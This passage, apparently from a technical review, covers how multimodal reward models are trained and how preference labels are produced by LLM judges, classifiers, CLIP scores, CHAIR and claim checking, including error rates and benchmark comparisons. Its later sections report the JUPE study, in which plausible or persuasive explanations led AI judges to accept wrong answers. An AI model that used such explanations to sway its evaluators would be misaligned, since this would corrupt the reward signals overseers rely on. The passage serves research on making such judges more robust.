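The method multiplies the main copy's loss by *w* before updating that copy, and treats *w* as a fixed number so that training can't reduce the loss by changing *w*. The text-only copy is discarded after training, so the reward model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

Suppose the main copy gives both responses in a pair the same score, so its loss is 0.69. If the text-only copy orders the pair correctly by 2 points, its loss is 0.13 and the weight is 0.16. If it orders the pair incorrectly by 2 points, its loss is 2.13 and the weight is 0.76. A pair in the second case therefore has almost five times the influence of a pair in the first.

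Average accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.5% on unfamiliar datasets and fell from 91.4% to 90.2% on familiar data. Shortcut-failure degradation fell in all six combinations. The method also improved smaller versions of the base model, by 6.4 points at two billion parameters and 6.8 points at four billion.

The researchers then used the reward models for best-of-64 selection, and GPT-4o graded the selected answers. On MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, the policy scored 43.4 without any selection. Selecting with the ordinary RLHF-V reward model lowered the score to 39.9, while selecting with the reweighted version raised it to 44.5. With the VLFeedback reward model, reweighting raised the score less, from 49.0 to 50.2.

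The gap between familiar and unfamiliar data is still nearly 12 points, down from 23. One likely reason is that reweighting can only emphasise pairs the dataset already contains. If POVID's training pairs resemble its test pairs, a fully trained text-only model fails on about one in 200, or some 80 pairs in the whole dataset. The method also doesn't filter out wrong labels, because a mislabelled pair on which both copies fail equally gets a weight of 0.5, more than a correct pair that text decides easily.

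Reweighting also targets just one family of shortcuts. *DynaCF* (2026) notes that many remedies need developers to define the shortcut in advance. Reweighting needs less, because the text-only copy finds the particular words or patterns by itself, but someone still has to suspect the text. A reward model that relied on image backgrounds would need a different second copy, which the researchers suggest but did not test. Research on text-only reward models gives little reason to expect such problems to disappear as models improve. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five strong text-only reward models and still found biases involving length, flattery and overconfidence, as well as a preference for the styles of particular models.

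### What new labels have to add

To check whether more labels of the same kind are worth buying, a developer can train one model on all the existing labels and another on half of them, then test both on pairs from another source. If the model trained on all the labels does clearly better, sampling error is still large and more labels should help. If the results are about equal, as they nearly were for VLFeedback at 3,000 and 79,000 questions, the money is better spent on different kinds of pairs.

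Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing new pairs of answers whose feature difference the earlier pairs cover least. In the fence example, that would mean comparing a correct answer with added detail against a wrong answer without it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes several similar methods for picking the comparisons expected to add the most information for a fixed labelling budget, though they often rely on local approximations to the reward model. They also depend on the model's features, so if its internal state barely represents the colour of the fence, they won't detect that colour is missing from the data.

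For image tasks, some of the new pairs should be impossible to decide from the text alone. For example, one photograph could show a red fence and another a blue fence, with the captions "a red fence" and "a blue fence" offered for both. A text-only model gives each caption the same score both times, so it can order at most one of the two pairs correctly. With only one of the photographs, it could still choose the true caption without seeing the image, because red fences may be more common in writing than blue ones.

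In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried a related idea on policies. They first found that DPO on 10,000 image questions worked about as well with the images removed. They then added pairs with the same answer but different images, one the original and the other a small random crop of it. Together with a second change to the loss, this lowered a three-billion-parameter model's hallucination rate on one benchmark from 56% to 42%. On another benchmark, however, the model's answers also mentioned fewer of the objects that were present.

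*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) supports the same principle with reinforcement learning on questions that have checkable answers. Under its rule, a task must be learnable, and answering correctly must require visual evidence. Adding a caption that gave away the answer cut the gain from training by nearly two thirds, even though the images and reward stayed the same.

A model trained with cropped images can learn to give low scores to anything that looks like a crop, regardless of the answer. Training on two complete photographs and their captions avoids this if it compares the photographs for each caption as well as the captions for each photograph. Each photograph and caption is then preferred once and rejected once, so a model has to match them to get more than half of the comparisons right.

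## What can replace the human annotator, and how does it produce a label?

To label the two horse captions, a program ranks them by scoring each one, comparing them directly or counting their errors. Some automatic assessors receive the photograph, while others receive a list of the objects in it, a reference answer or only text. Many of the errors below occur because an assessor can't check a caption against information it doesn't have.

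### Judges that grade whole answers

The most direct replacement for a human annotator is a general vision-language model prompted with the annotator's instructions. Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *VLFeedback*, labelled 82,400 questions this way. For each question, they collected answers from at least four models drawn at random from a pool of twelve. GPT-4V received the image, the question and four answers together, and rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethical considerations. The researchers averaged the three ratings, marked the answer with the higher average in each pair as chosen, and discarded ties, which left 399,400 preference pairs.

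Suppose GPT-4V rates the red-fence caption 5 on all three aspects and the blue-fence caption 4, 2 and 5. The averages are 5 and 3.67, so the red-fence caption is chosen. Averaging works less well when answers differ in several ways. A short, accurate caption rated 3, 5 and 5 averages 4.33, while a detailed caption with one invented object might get 5, 4 and 5, which averages 4.67. The detailed caption is then chosen, even though its faithfulness rating is lower.

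The ratings may not separate the aspects cleanly. In VLFeedback, the faithfulness and helpfulness ratings had much the same distribution, and the researchers suspect that an answer's apparent helpfulness influenced its faithfulness rating.

GPT-4V was also one of the twelve models that wrote answers. It rated its own answers 4.70 on average and the next-best model's 3.95. GPT-4V was probably the strongest model in the pool, so the gap doesn't prove favouritism, but the ratings alone can't rule it out. The researchers therefore trained one policy on pairs in which GPT-4V's answer always won, whatever its rating. The policy's score on the perception part of a benchmark called MME fell from 1,439 to 1,210. Training on pairs in which the longest answer always won lowered the score to 1,334, while training on pairs chosen by the ratings raised it to 1,540. The ratings evidently contain useful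 information beyond which model wrote an answer and how long it is.

Grading all four answers in one request also lowers the cost. The paper puts it at 0.4 cents per question and calls this 1/45 of the human cost, although 1/45 of the 50 cents it lists for a human label is about 1.1 cents. Either figure puts the whole dataset below $1,000. The same number of human comparisons would cost about $120,000 at the 30 cents each that the LLaVA-RLHF team paid. *DA-DPO* (2026) nevertheless describes both human annotation and large-model inference as prohibitively expensive. A judge's cost does rise quickly if it compares every pair separately or writes long reasoning.

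A cheaper option is to train an open model to imitate a commercial judge. *LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned an open vision-language model on 113,000 evaluation examples. In about 73,000 of them, GPT-4o scored a single answer and justified the score. The other 40,000 were comparisons between answers. About 25,000 of these were based on GPT-4V's ratings in VLFeedback, and 15,000 (about 13% of all the examples) were based on human labels from LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V.

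In one training example, a caption that counts four red cars on a small train is labeled better than one that counts six. GPT-4o wrote the reasons for comparisons like this after it received the verdict. If the verdict was wrong, the critic learned both the wrong verdict and a plausible argument for it.

To label a policy's answers, the trained critic compares them in every possible order. With *K* answers there are *K*(*K* − 1) ordered pairs. If *a*ᵢⱼ is the critic's score for answer *j* relative to answer *i*, the total for answer *i* is

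$$r_i = \sum_{k \neq i} a_{ki} - \sum_{l \neq i} a_{il}$$

The critic compares every two answers in both orders, and the answers with the highest and lowest totals become the preference pair. Five answers therefore require 20 comparisons and yield one preference pair. If the critic gives a fixed bonus to whichever answer comes second, the bonus cancels because each answer gains it when second and loses it when first. But a critic that mistakes a red fence for a blue one does so in both orders, so that error stays in the totals.

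Keeping only the top and bottom answers makes their order easier to get right, because they usually differ a lot in quality. But an answer can also reach the top because the critic overrates it, so large scoring errors are more common among the kept answers than among all the answers.

### A classifier trained on human marks

A discriminator has a narrower task than a judge, since it only has to mark text as right or wrong. In *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023) trained one on M-HalDetect, a set of 16,000 image descriptions. Ten annotators had marked parts of each description as accurate, inaccurate or "analysis" (subjective interpretation), with "unsure" as a last resort. InstructBLIP generated all the descriptions, four for each of 4,000 photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes.

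The researchers replaced InstructBLIP's last layer with a classifier and trained it to predict a label at the end of each sentence. A sentence counts as inaccurate if any part of it is. For a description with *m* sentences, the score is essentially

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p_j$$

where *p*ⱼ is the estimated probability that sentence *j* contains no hallucination. The team used this score for best-of-N, but the descriptions with the highest and lowest scores could equally form a preference pair. If the classifier gives the red-fence caption a probability of 0.9 and the blue-fence caption 0.2, their scores are −0.11 and −1.61, and the red-fence caption is chosen.

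Because the score is an average, padding can hide an error. Adding three harmless sentences with a probability of 0.98 each raises the blue-fence caption's score from −1.61 to −0.42. This is higher than the −0.51 for an accurate one-sentence caption to which the classifier gives a probability of only 0.6. Gunjal and colleagues found a related problem in their first version, which counted analysis as accurate and gave very high scores to subjective text, such as a remark that the image captures the bustle of a city street. Switching to a version with a separate class for analysis reduced the problem.

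The discriminator can label any number of new captions, but all its human supervision comes from 16,000 descriptions by one early model. If those descriptions contain few mistakes about the colour of a fence, the discriminator has little basis for judging the horse captions, and using it to label a million similar pairs adds no human information about colour. The dataset also treats unmarked words as accurate, so any hallucination an annotator missed became an example of accurate text.

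The discriminator worked on other models' descriptions, but unevenly. Choosing the best of 64 descriptions cut InstructBLIP's hallucination rate by 55%. With 16 descriptions, the reduction was 57% for mPLUG-Owl and only 15% for LLaVA. LLaVA may make mistakes that the discriminator hasn't learned to detect, or its 16 descriptions may have been too similar for selection to help much.

### Similarity scores and lists of objects

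CLIP needs no preference labels at all. It converts the image into one vector and the text into another, and developers train it on images and their captions so that matching vectors point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\text{similarity}(v,t) = \frac{v \cdot t}{\|v\|\,\|t\|}$$

and the caption with the higher score becomes the chosen one. Wijaya, Nguyen and Cheung (2024), in *Synth-Align*, describe a method called CLIP-DPO that built a dataset of about 750,000 examples with such scores.

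Some evidence suggests that similarity picks up hallucinations. *Seeing is Believing* (2024) tested three vision-language models, comparing CLIP's score for each sentence a model wrote with the probability the model gave that sentence. CLIP's score was generally better at identifying hallucinated sentences, especially late in an answer.

The horse captions are difficult for CLIP. Most of the blue-fence caption fits the photograph, so one wrong colour may lower its score only slightly, and with longer captions a small difference in wording could easily outweigh that drop. The caption "two red horses beside a brown fence" might also score well, because it has the right colours on the wrong things, and a single vector can fail to preserve which colour belongs to which thing. The original CLIP also accepts at most 77 tokens of text, so developers have to split a long answer into sentences and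 score them separately.

Comparing a caption with a list of objects makes the check more explicit. The best-known version is CHAIR, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, designed for captions of COCO photographs. It converts each word to its singular form and uses a list of synonyms to match it to one of 80 object categories, so "player" counts as a person. The objects that are really present come from two human sources, the labelled outlines in COCO and the captions that people wrote for the same image. CHAIR needs both because people don't mention everything they see, while the outlines cover "dining table" but not every coffee table. It then computes two rates:

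$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

In one of the researchers' examples, a caption describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the image has no bench. One of the three objects in the caption is wrong, so CHAIR*ᵢ* is 0.33.

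A developer could label pairs by choosing the caption with the lower CHAIR*ᵢ*, but both captions for the horse photograph score zero, so the pair is a tie and gets no label. "Horse" is one of the 80 categories, "fence" isn't, and CHAIR ignores colour. If the second caption had also mentioned a dog, its CHAIR*ᵢ* would be 0.5 and it would lose because of the dog, not the fence.

CHAIR also favours captions that mention less. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports recall alongside it, the share of the objects in an image that the caption mentions, so that a model can't appear to improve just by leaving things out. Longer answers make this bias worse. Researchers still use CHAIR. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, applies it to descriptions of up to 512 tokens and calculates the second rate over whole captions instead of sentences.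 If 5% of object mentions are wrong, independently of each other, a caption with three objects has a 14% chance of containing a hallucination, and one with fifteen has a 54% chance. A rule that rejects any caption with a wrong object would therefore mostly favour short captions.

CHAIR works only on images that people have already annotated, but an open-vocabulary detector doesn't need those annotations. It takes an image and a phrase such as "blue fence" and returns the regions that seem to match, with a confidence for each. A developer extracts the objects from two candidate captions, runs the detector on each object and prefers the caption with fewer undetected objects. The result depends on the confidence threshold, since a low threshold accepts invented objects and a high one rejects real objects that are small or partly hidden. The detector may also match "blue fence" to a red fence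 because the noun fits.

### Checking one claim at a time

A more thorough method is to check each claim in an answer against the image. RLAIF-V, a method and dataset from 2024, does this by having a language model break the answer into short claims and turn each into a yes-or-no question. A vision-language model answers the questions, and the candidate answer with fewer rejected claims becomes the chosen one. *DAMA* (2025) notes that RLAIF-V relies on open models such as LLaVA-NeXT instead of a commercial judge.

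For the blue-fence caption, the questions would be whether there are two horses, whether they are brown, whether they are beside a fence and whether the fence is blue. A model that answers correctly rejects one of the four claims in this caption and none in the red-fence caption. Each question is much easier than grading a whole paragraph, so a fairly weak model can do useful work. But the labels can't be better than the model's answers, and *DT2IT-MRM* argues that the limited ability of the open models affects the quality of RLAIF-V's data.

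Counting rejected claims puts long answers at a disadvantage. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims. Even if every claim were true, the long airport answer from earlier, with about ten claims, would average 0.5 false rejections, while the short answer, with one claim, would average 0.05. Using the share of rejected claims instead reduces this bias but allows padding, since adding several obviously true claims to an answer lowers the share without removing a false one.

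Neither rule penalises an answer for what it leaves out, which may affect the trained model. In results compiled by Wijaya and colleagues, training LLaVA-1.5-7B on RLAIF-V reduced its hallucination rate on one benchmark from 51.0% to 29.2%. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are in an image, precision rose from 89.1% to 94.6%, but accuracy fell from 86.1% to 81.6%. If half of the questions are about objects that are present, these figures imply that the model missed about 33% of them after training, up from 18%. It apparently became less likely to confirm that an object was present, as would be expected if the labels penalise false claims but not omissions.

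When a question has a known answer, an assessor can compare responses with that answer instead of working everything out from the image. A simple program can check a number or a multiple-choice letter. For longer answers, a judge receives the known answer as a reference along with the responses. If the reference is "two brown horses next to a red fence", the judge can reject the blue-fence caption from the text alone.

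This fails when the reference is wrong or incomplete. If a third caption correctly mentions a farmer in the background, a judge can't confirm the detail from the reference and may mark it as a hallucination if it relies too heavily on the text. Checking only the final result also misses flawed reasoning, which the experts for Multimodal RewardBench found behind many correct answers.

### Reward models that label new data

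Developers can also use an existing reward model to label new answers. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) builds preference pairs this way and uses them in DPO, both for models that generate images and for models that answer questions about them. The pairs reflect whatever the reward model learned, including its shortcuts.

The inheritance is clearest when the reward model can't process images. For Synth-Align, earlier called PDS-DPO, Wijaya and colleagues had GPT-4 write prompts for an image generator. They generated four pictures per prompt and kept the one an image reward model scored highest. GPT-4o wrote a question about the picture, and open vision-language models supplied four answers. ArmoRM, a text-only reward model, scored the answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became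 the chosen and rejected responses, respectively.

In the paper's formula, ArmoRM's score depends only on the answer, so it cannot determine the colour of the fence in the horse photograph. ArmoRM can still detect repetition, contradictions and vague speculation, and the paper's examples of rejected answers mostly have these faults.

Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 of these pairs improved several results. The hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, a test of open-ended answers, fell from 51.0% to 25.0%. On Object HalBench, which uses CHAIR, the share of captions with an absent object fell from 66.8% to 40.7%, but absent objects rose from 12.7% to 24.8% of all objects mentioned. Both can happen if the new captions mention far fewer objects. The policy may have learned to write more concise captions without becoming much better at matching them to the image.

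A caption can give text-only models some information about the image. In *From Captions to Rewards (CAREVL)*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a large vision-language model describe each image, then gave the description and two candidate answers to five text-only reward models, each of which voted for one answer. GPT-4o, which received the image itself, also chose one. If at least four of the five votes matched GPT-4o's choice, the researchers treated the label as reliable and trained their reward model on it directly.

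For the other pairs, GPT-4o's verdict remained the label if neither answer had four votes. If four or five votes went against GPT-4o, the vote became the label instead. The partly trained reward model then wrote ten judgments of each pair, and another language model scored them. The best judgment that agreed with the label became the chosen response for DPO, and the rest became rejected responses.

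For the horse photograph, the five voters can easily pick the right caption if the description mentions a red fence, but they can only guess if it leaves out the colour. Five independent guesses would give one side at least four votes 37.5% of the time, so the voters would overturn a correct verdict from GPT-4o in about 19% of such pairs. A description that wrongly calls the fence blue is worse, because it could mislead all five at once. The voters aren't very independent in any case, since three are Skywork models and two of those are versions of the same model.

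On VL-RewardBench, the best CAREVL model reached 70.7% overall, ahead of GPT-4o's 65.8%. Almost all of the gain came from general requests, where CAREVL scored 76.7% and GPT-4o 49.1%. The two were nearly equal on hallucination (68.8% and 67.6%), and CAREVL was worse on reasoning (60.8% against 70.5%). The text-only voters probably contributed more information about what people like in an answer than about what is in the image.

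### Five steps in DT2IT-MRM

In DT2IT-MRM, released in April 2026, Zhang and colleagues combine several of these methods and add checks for their known faults. Their labels come from GPT-5.2, a commercial judge, and the process has five steps:

1. They take questions with reference answers from existing training datasets. The questions cover photographs, charts, documents, science, mathematics and safety.
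2. They pick one of six vision-language models at random and have it write all the candidate answers to a question.
3. GPT-5.2 receives the image, the reference answer and all the candidates together. It writes its own answer first, then scores each candidate from 0 to 10 on accuracy, helpfulness, completeness, language quality, creativity and ethics. It also chooses a weight for each criterion, and the weighted average is the candidate's listwise score.
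4. If all the candidates score low, a commercial model writes a better answer with the reference in view. If all score high, the original model answers again from a version of the image with added noise, which usually produces worse answers.
5. GPT-5.2 scores every candidate again on its own, which gives a pointwise score. The researchers keep a pair only if both scores put the same answer first.

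The second step addresses a weakness of datasets such as MM-RLHF, in which a fixed set of models writes the answers. The chosen answers often come from the stronger models, so a reward model can learn to recognise their style and ignore the image. If one model writes both horse captions, style is a much weaker clue. The fourth step partly undoes this benefit, because it adds an answer from a second model that is meant to be the preferred one and may have a recognisable style. The researchers vary which commercial model writes these answers to limit the problem.

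The fifth step targets position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the list. An answer scored alone has no position, so a pair that was in the right order only because of position bias will often fail the second test. However, GPT-5.2 produces both scores from the same image and reference. If it overlooks the colour of the fence when scoring the list, it may well do so again when scoring the caption alone, and the wrong pair stays in the data.

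The researchers tested the later steps by training a reward model on the data available after each one. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column pools the pairs from all three benchmarks.

| Data after | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listwise scoring | 355,000 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.1 |
| Added diversity | 405,000 | 75.6 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 76.9 |
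| Pointwise scoring | 337,000 | 77.7 | 78.8 | 81.2 | 78.7 |

The ablation supports pointwise scoring more strongly than added diversity. Pointwise scoring improved the overall result by 1.8 points even though it removed 68,000 pairs. Added diversity improved it by 0.8 points, which is not much larger than the sampling error on about 6,100 test pairs, and it also added 50,000 pairs. The ablation didn't test the single writer or the reference answer, the main differences between this process and VLFeedback's, so how much each contributes is unknown.

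The second scoring removed 17% of the pairs, which also gives a rough idea of how reliable the scores are. If the two scorings made independent mistakes at the same rate, and ties were rare, each would be wrong on about 9% of pairs, and about 1% of the remaining labels would be wrong. But GPT-5.2 may repeat some mistakes in both scorings, and these don't show up as disagreements, so 1% is best read as a lower limit on the true error rate.

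### Distilled pairs and human pairs at equal size

Zhang and colleagues also compared their "distilled" pairs (those labelled by a stronger model) with four existing datasets. They trained one reward model on each dataset and another on an equal number of their own pairs. People labelled MM-RLHF, and automatic methods produced the other three, including MMPR v1.2, most of which came from checking final answers.

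| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF (human) | 50,000 | 51.2 | 75.7 | 94.7 | 71.2 |
| DT2IT-MRM | 50,000 | 75.9 | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.5 |
| RLAIF-V | 83,000 | 77.9 | 71.9 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| DT2IT-MRM | 83,000 | 76.3 | 79.1 | 76.5 | 78.5 |
| VLFeedback | 317,000 | 63.4 | 74.9 | 81.8 | 72.7 |
| DT2IT-MRM | 317,000 | 77.9 | 79.1 | 80.6 | 78.9 |
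| MMPR v1.2 | 337,000 | 70.9 | 64.4 | 73.5 | 65.9 |
| DT2IT-MRM | 337,000 | 77.7 | 78.8 | 81.2 | 78.7 |

The reward model trained on 50,000 distilled pairs reached 77.5% overall accuracy, and the one trained on 50,000 human-labeled pairs reached 71.2%, a difference of about 390 of the 6,128 test pairs. The model trained on distilled data got roughly 310 more pairs right on VL-RewardBench, where the model trained on human labels did little better than chance, and about 110 more on Multimodal RewardBench. On MM-RLHF's own benchmark, the model trained on human labels was 17.6 points more accurate, but the benchmark is so small that this is a difference of only about 30 pairs.

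The experiment doesn't test whether GPT-5.2 labels answers more accurately than people do. The two datasets contain different questions, and different models wrote the answers. The pool for DT2IT-MRM included GPT-5-chat and other models newer than those used for MM-RLHF. GPT-5.2 also had reference answers. Any of these differences could produce a better reward model even if every label in both datasets were correct.

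The choice of models that write the answers could alone have a large effect. A reward model trained on MM-RLHF can learn to prefer the style of the stronger writers, which would help it on a benchmark built from the same models' answers and hurt it elsewhere. The MM-RLHF results roughly fit this pattern. That benchmark's questions and annotators are also the closest match to those in the reward model's training data.

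The other rows also suggest that the source of the labels isn't the main factor. MM-RLHF's 71.2% is slightly below RLAIF-V and VLFeedback and well above MMPR v1.2, even though MMPR v1.2 supplied almost seven times as many pairs. Quantity also mattered little within DT2IT-MRM, where increasing the number of pairs from 50,000 to 337,000 added 1.2 points.

To compare the labels themselves, researchers would have to give the same questions and answers to people and to GPT-5.2, then train one reward model on each set of labels. They would also have to decide whether both get the reference answers, since an annotator who already knows that the fence is red has a much easier job than one who has to determine its color from the photograph.

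## How often are automatic assessors wrong, and is there a pattern?

Benchmarks allow a limited version of that comparison, because researchers can count how often a judge disagrees with their trusted labels.

### Agreement with trusted labels

Zhang and colleagues compared the choices of GPT-5.2, the judge behind the DT2IT-MRM data, with the labels in three benchmarks. It agreed with the labels on 70.2% of the pairs in VL-RewardBench, 75.3% in Multimodal RewardBench and 68.2% in MM-RLHF-RewardBench, so it reversed roughly a quarter to a third of the pairs.

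Accuracy varies a lot with the type of question. The table shows percent accuracy on the categories of Multimodal RewardBench, with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for comparison.

| Category | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| General correctness | 62.6 | 60.7 |
| General preference | 69.0 | 57.5 |
| Knowledge | 72.0 | 77.5 |
| Mathematics | 67.6 | 78.2 |
| Coding | 62.1 | 62.5 |
| Safety | 74.8 | 99.8 |
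| Visual question answering | 87.2 | 85.9 |

The 99.8% score on safety is very weak evidence of good judgment. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) leaves these pairs out of its tests because the chosen answer is "Unclear" in every one, so a judge that always picks "Unclear" gets a perfect score. Li and colleagues, who supplied the horse captions, ran into the same problem when they trained reward models with one recipe on backbones of different sizes. The model with two billion parameters scored 99.8% on the safety pairs, and the one with eight billion scored 18.7%. They traced the gap to answer length, because one model favored longer answers and the other shorter ones.

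Safety also accounts for much of GPT-5.2's apparent improvement over GPT-4o. On the 4,711 released pairs, Li and colleagues measured GPT-4o's overall accuracy at 72.8%, only 2.5 points below GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 scored 25 points higher on safety and also did better on knowledge and mathematics, but it scored 11.5 points lower on general preference.

GPT-5.2 is only slightly better than guessing on those pairs, where neither answer is more correct than the other. It also scored 52.5% on the general requests in VL-RewardBench, which is within sampling error of chance. It scored 76.7% on reasoning, so a model can evidently judge reasoning well and still be poor at predicting what people like. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model from Anthropic, showed the opposite pattern, with 68.1% on general requests and 60.8% on reasoning.

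*MJ1* lists a score of 76.3% on Multimodal RewardBench 2 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out at about the same time as GPT-5.2. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 70.9%. These scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-5.2's because the benchmark also covers generated and edited images, but the Gemini models also put about one pair in four in the wrong order. The JUPE experiments described below include later models, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but measure something other than pairwise accuracy.

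### Why the error rate on training data differs

A judge's error rate on a benchmark can differ from its error rate on training pairs, depending on how the benchmark selects its pairs. VL-RewardBench selected most of its pairs for difficulty. Suppose one training pair in five is that hard, and a judge is right on 60% of the hard pairs and 95% of the others. It would score 60% on a benchmark of only hard pairs and 88% on the training pairs. Selection can also make a benchmark easier, as when Multimodal RewardBench leaves out ties.

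The error rate also depends on the mix of questions. If GPT-5.2's results in each category held for training data, it would mislabel about 14% of pairs in a set of short visual questions and over 40% in a set of general preferences.

Some of the disagreements are errors in the benchmark. If a judge is right with probability *a*, and the trusted label is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the judge, the two agree with probability

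$$A = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

The earlier calculation for Multimodal RewardBench gave an error rate of 2% to 6% for a majority of three annotators. GPT-5.2's observed agreement of 75.3% would then mean a true accuracy between 76% and 79%. The correction is larger for matters of taste, because those labels are less certain. But even if a fifth of the general preference labels were wrong, GPT-5.2's true accuracy on them would be only 62.5%, compared with the observed 57.5%.

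Reference answers probably make the biggest difference. GPT-5.2 had to work out the answer from the image on the benchmarks, but it received a reference answer in the DT2IT-MRM labelling process. Zhang and colleagues argue that a judge's verdict is fundamentally unreliable if the judge can't answer the question itself. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) reports that a reference raised GPT-4o's recall, the share of relevant cases that a judge finds, from 0.34 to 0.70, and a Gemini 3 judge's recall from 0.32 to 0.48. But precision, the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right, fell.

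The reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on 337,000 of GPT-5.2's labels supports the same view. It scored 77.7% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 70.2% for GPT-5.2 itself. This would be surprising if 30% of its training labels had been wrong in the same ways, though random errors partly cancel out in training and could explain some of the gap.

Pairwise accuracy doesn't show whether label errors are random (unrelated to the content of the answers) or systematic (recurring with some feature of them). To find a systematic error, researchers have to change one feature, hold everything else fixed and see whether the assessor's verdict changes.

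### How explanations change the verdict

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, ran such an experiment on explanations. The main part of their benchmark, JUPE, has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause hallucinations. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly. Fourteen judges then received each image, question and answer, without a reference answer, and rated the answer on a four-point scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct.

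Each judge rated every answer without an explanation and again with different explanations attached. A "plain" explanation is a justification of 80 to 100 words that GPT-5.4 mini wrote after it had the answer. For a chart question about which country ended with the second-lowest GDP per person, the plain explanation for the answer "Ethiopia" describes the right-hand ends of the lines, with Pakistan at the bottom and Ethiopia just above it. Other explanations were the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini produced along with the answer, or that reasoning rewritten with one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as compliments or threats.

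The two controls were generic text about "key visual elements" that would fit any question and an explanation borrowed from a different question in the same field. The table gives the average rejection rates of the 14 judges, in percent.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 23.3 |
| Plain | 29.7 | 12.6 |
| Reasoning produced with the answer | 28.6 | 11.7 |
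| Persuasive | 29.9 | 12.6 |
| Generic | 45.5 | 25.1 |
| Borrowed from another question | 74.5 | 54.0 |

The judges accepted most of the wrong answers even without an explanation. The questions were hard, and when the judges answered them directly they were right only 52% of the time on average. Adding a plain explanation lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong answers by 12.7 points. Persuasion techniques did not lower this rate further, and those with the strongest rhetoric had no more effect than the mildest.

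Overall accuracy fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges also accepted more of the right answers. With a plain explanation, the average judge accepted about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers and about 9 more of the 84 right ones. That is a net loss of about 3 correct judgments in 180, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would hardly notice the change.

Judges also accepted answers that they had previously called definitely incorrect. They did so 36% to 39% of the time when the answer came with a plausible explanation, but only 10% of the time when it came with the generic text.

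### Worse judgment or a lower threshold?

Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory, a method from psychology for analysing yes-or-no decisions, to find out what had changed. It assumes that each answer gives the judge an impression of how correct it looks, and that the judge accepts the answer if the impression exceeds a threshold. If *W* is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and *R* is the share of right answers that it rejects, then

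$$d' = z(W) - z(R), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(W) + z(R)\,]$$

where *z* converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. The discriminability *d′* is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong answers, in standard deviations. The criterion *c* is the position of the threshold, and a lower value means that the judge accepts more readily.

Explanations made the judges more willing to accept answers, with no clear effect on how well they told right answers from wrong ones. In the table's averages, adding a plain explanation lowers the threshold *c* from −0.46 to −0.84 and raises discriminability *d′* only slightly, from 0.54 to 0.61. Cai and colleagues also calculated the changes separately for each judge. The threshold fell by an average of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.50), and discriminability rose by an average of 0.04, with an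 interval that easily includes zero.

In the controls, generic text moved the threshold slightly towards rejection, and a borrowed explanation moved it a long way in that direction. Extra text alone therefore can't be the reason for the greater acceptance; the explanation has to support the particular answer.

JUPE tests answers one at a time, but a reward model's preference data compares two. If both answers come with an explanation, both benefit and their order may not change. The judge is most likely to misorder a pair when only the wrong answer has an explanation. In the signal-detection model, a plain explanation raises the judge's impression of an answer by about 0.38, which shrinks the right answer's lead from 0.54 to 0.16. If the judge prefers whichever answer makes the better impression, it orders the pair correctly about 55% of the time instead of 65%. This is only a rough estimate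 from averages, but it shows how a change that lowers accuracy by under two points on single answers could lower it by ten on certain pairs.

Ordinary chatbot responses combine the answer and the explanation in one text. When Cai and colleagues did the same, the explanation raised the ratings of wrong answers by 20% to 23% of the scale, compared with about 14% in the main format.

### Which judges resisted, and what helped

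The open judges, which have 2 to 32 billion parameters, rejected wrong answers about 20 percentage points less often when given a plausible explanation. InternVL3.5-8B's rejection rate fell from 41.7% to 10.4% with a plain explanation. For four of the six commercial judges, rejection rates fell by 4 to 13 points across the three kinds of plausible explanation. GPT-5.4's rate, for example, fell from 35.4% to 27.1%.

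The two exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rose from 61.5% to 67.7% with a plain explanation, and GPT-5.6 Luna, which rose from 28.1% to 38.5%. These gains amount to 6 and 10 more of the 96 wrong answers, so they are less certain than the average. Gemini 3.1 Pro's threshold moved by about the same small amount for plausible and generic text, so the explanation's content seems to have had little influence on it. GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones with any text of this kind, even generic text. It also became more accepting on a second dataset of questions about everyday photographs.

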